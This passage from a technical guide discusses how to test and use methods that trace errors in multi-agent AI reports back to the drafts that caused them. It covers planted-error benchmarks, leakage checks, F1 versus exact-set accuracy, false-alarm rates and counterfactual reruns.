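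The version without errors is the main control. A wrong claim counts as an effect of the planted error only if it appears more often in runs with that error than in the control runs. Who&When Pro applies a similar rule. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the planted errors that turn a success into a failure. When drafts A and B both contain the error, one of them may have been enough to put it in the answer, but a reviewer has to correct both.

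The team should also make sure that only the error distinguishes a planted draft, which is why step 2 includes rewriting the correct drafts. Hidden data can also reveal which draft was planted. Guo and colleagues found that a progress record would have revealed the planted step in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro, so they removed the record. A good check, adapted from Xu and Gao, is to train a simple classifier on the drafts from some questions, without the final answers, and test it on drafts from other questions. If it can pick out the planted drafts, a high score for a tracing method is weak evidence that the method works.

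The team should report both F1 and how often a method names exactly the right set, because a method can score well on F1 by blaming everything. On Aegis, a benchmark where a method must name all the faulty agents, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent gave an F1 of 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. With three drafts, if the error were equally often in one, two or all three, a method that always named all three would have an F1 of 0.80 but be exactly right only a third of the time.

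A test with only planted errors could also lead the team to choose the wrong method. On another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that counted words each found the first error in 50.3% of failures. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). Xu and Gao note that the two kinds of failure also came from different types of task, which may explain part of the difference. The team should therefore add real errors from its past reports, even if it has only a few dozen, and score them separately.

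With 100 cases in a version, a method that names the right drafts 80 times has a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 71% to 87%. That is narrow enough to reject a poor method but too wide to choose between two good ones. Repeated runs on the same question don't count as separate cases, because their results will resemble each other.

In the last part of the test, some human reviewers should get the answer and the drafts, and others should also get the trace. The team can then compare how many planted errors each group finds, how many correct claims it rejects and how long it takes. Giving reviewers a wrong trace in some cases would show whether they rely on traces too much.

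### What a flag is worth

The share of correct warnings depends on how common errors are. Suppose a system's reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are flawed. A tracing program with a check for errors flags 80% of the flawed claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

correct flags: 0.80 × 50 = 40

false alarms: 0.10 × 950 = 95

share of flags that are correct: 40 / (40 + 95) = 0.296

The program catches most of the errors, but only about 30% of its flags are correct. It also misses ten flawed claims, which a reviewer might now trust more because they have no flag.

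Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the remaining errors does. If the program caught all 50 flawed claims, that share would rise only to 34%. If it still caught 40 but wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound claims, it would raise 19 false alarms, and 68% of its flags would be correct. With ten flawed claims in 1,000, the original program would raise 99 false alarms and eight correct flags, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A test in which half the claims contain planted errors would hide this problem.

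BLADE's results show a similar difference between planted and natural errors. When BLADE found that an agent had misused a source, that step was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases in the Magentic-One runs with planted errors, but only 11.9% on Who&When. Some of the other steps it flagged may have been real mistakes that did not decide the outcome.

### Matching the method to the decision

How accurate a trace has to be depends on what someone will do with it.

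| Decision | Suitable method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: choosing which claims to check first | Entailment table, with attention scores if the weights are available | Few missed errors at low cost |
| Debugging: finding what to change | Removing groups of drafts or editing one fact, then rerunning | Complete inputs and enough runs |
| Assigning responsibility | Logs and reruns from a saved state, with a person making the judgment | A tested rerun procedure and agreed rules for blame |
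| Blocking release | A direct check of the claim against a trusted source | Very few false alarms |

The program in the example would already be useful for triage. If checking a claim takes five minutes, the 135 flagged claims take about 11 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. The reviewer should also check a random sample of claims without flags, to estimate how many errors the program misses.

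In debugging, a wrong trace does limited damage because the developer can test the proposed fix. If changing draft A's instructions doesn't stop the error, the developer can check draft B. Adding reruns of the system raised step accuracy on TraceElephant only from 30.3% to 33.3%, but reruns are more useful once the developer has a specific change to test.

Assigning responsibility requires stronger evidence, particularly when one company supplied an agent and another ran the synthesizer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log isn't enough to tell whether an earlier event caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want anyone who blames an earlier event to restore the system to a saved state, change only that event in what the agent sees, and run it again. They would also accept a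 method that has passed such tests on representative cases.

The restored state also has to be correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The experiment didn't involve a language model, and the final grades were the same throughout, so it doesn't show how often such a fault would change which part of a system is blamed. But because a faulty restoration can cause differences by itself, a tracer should rerun the unchanged system and compare it with the original before testing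 any change. Exact repetition may be impossible with a commercial model, in which case the comparison has to use many runs of each version.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a person remain responsible for consequential judgments about causes. That person may have to conclude that several agents share the blame.

Blocking a release based on a trace alone would rarely be practical. If the program wrongly flags each sound claim 10% of the time, independently of the others, a report with 20 sound claims has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of getting at least one flag. A better rule is to hold the report until someone has checked the flagged claims, and to block it if a trusted source contradicts one of them.
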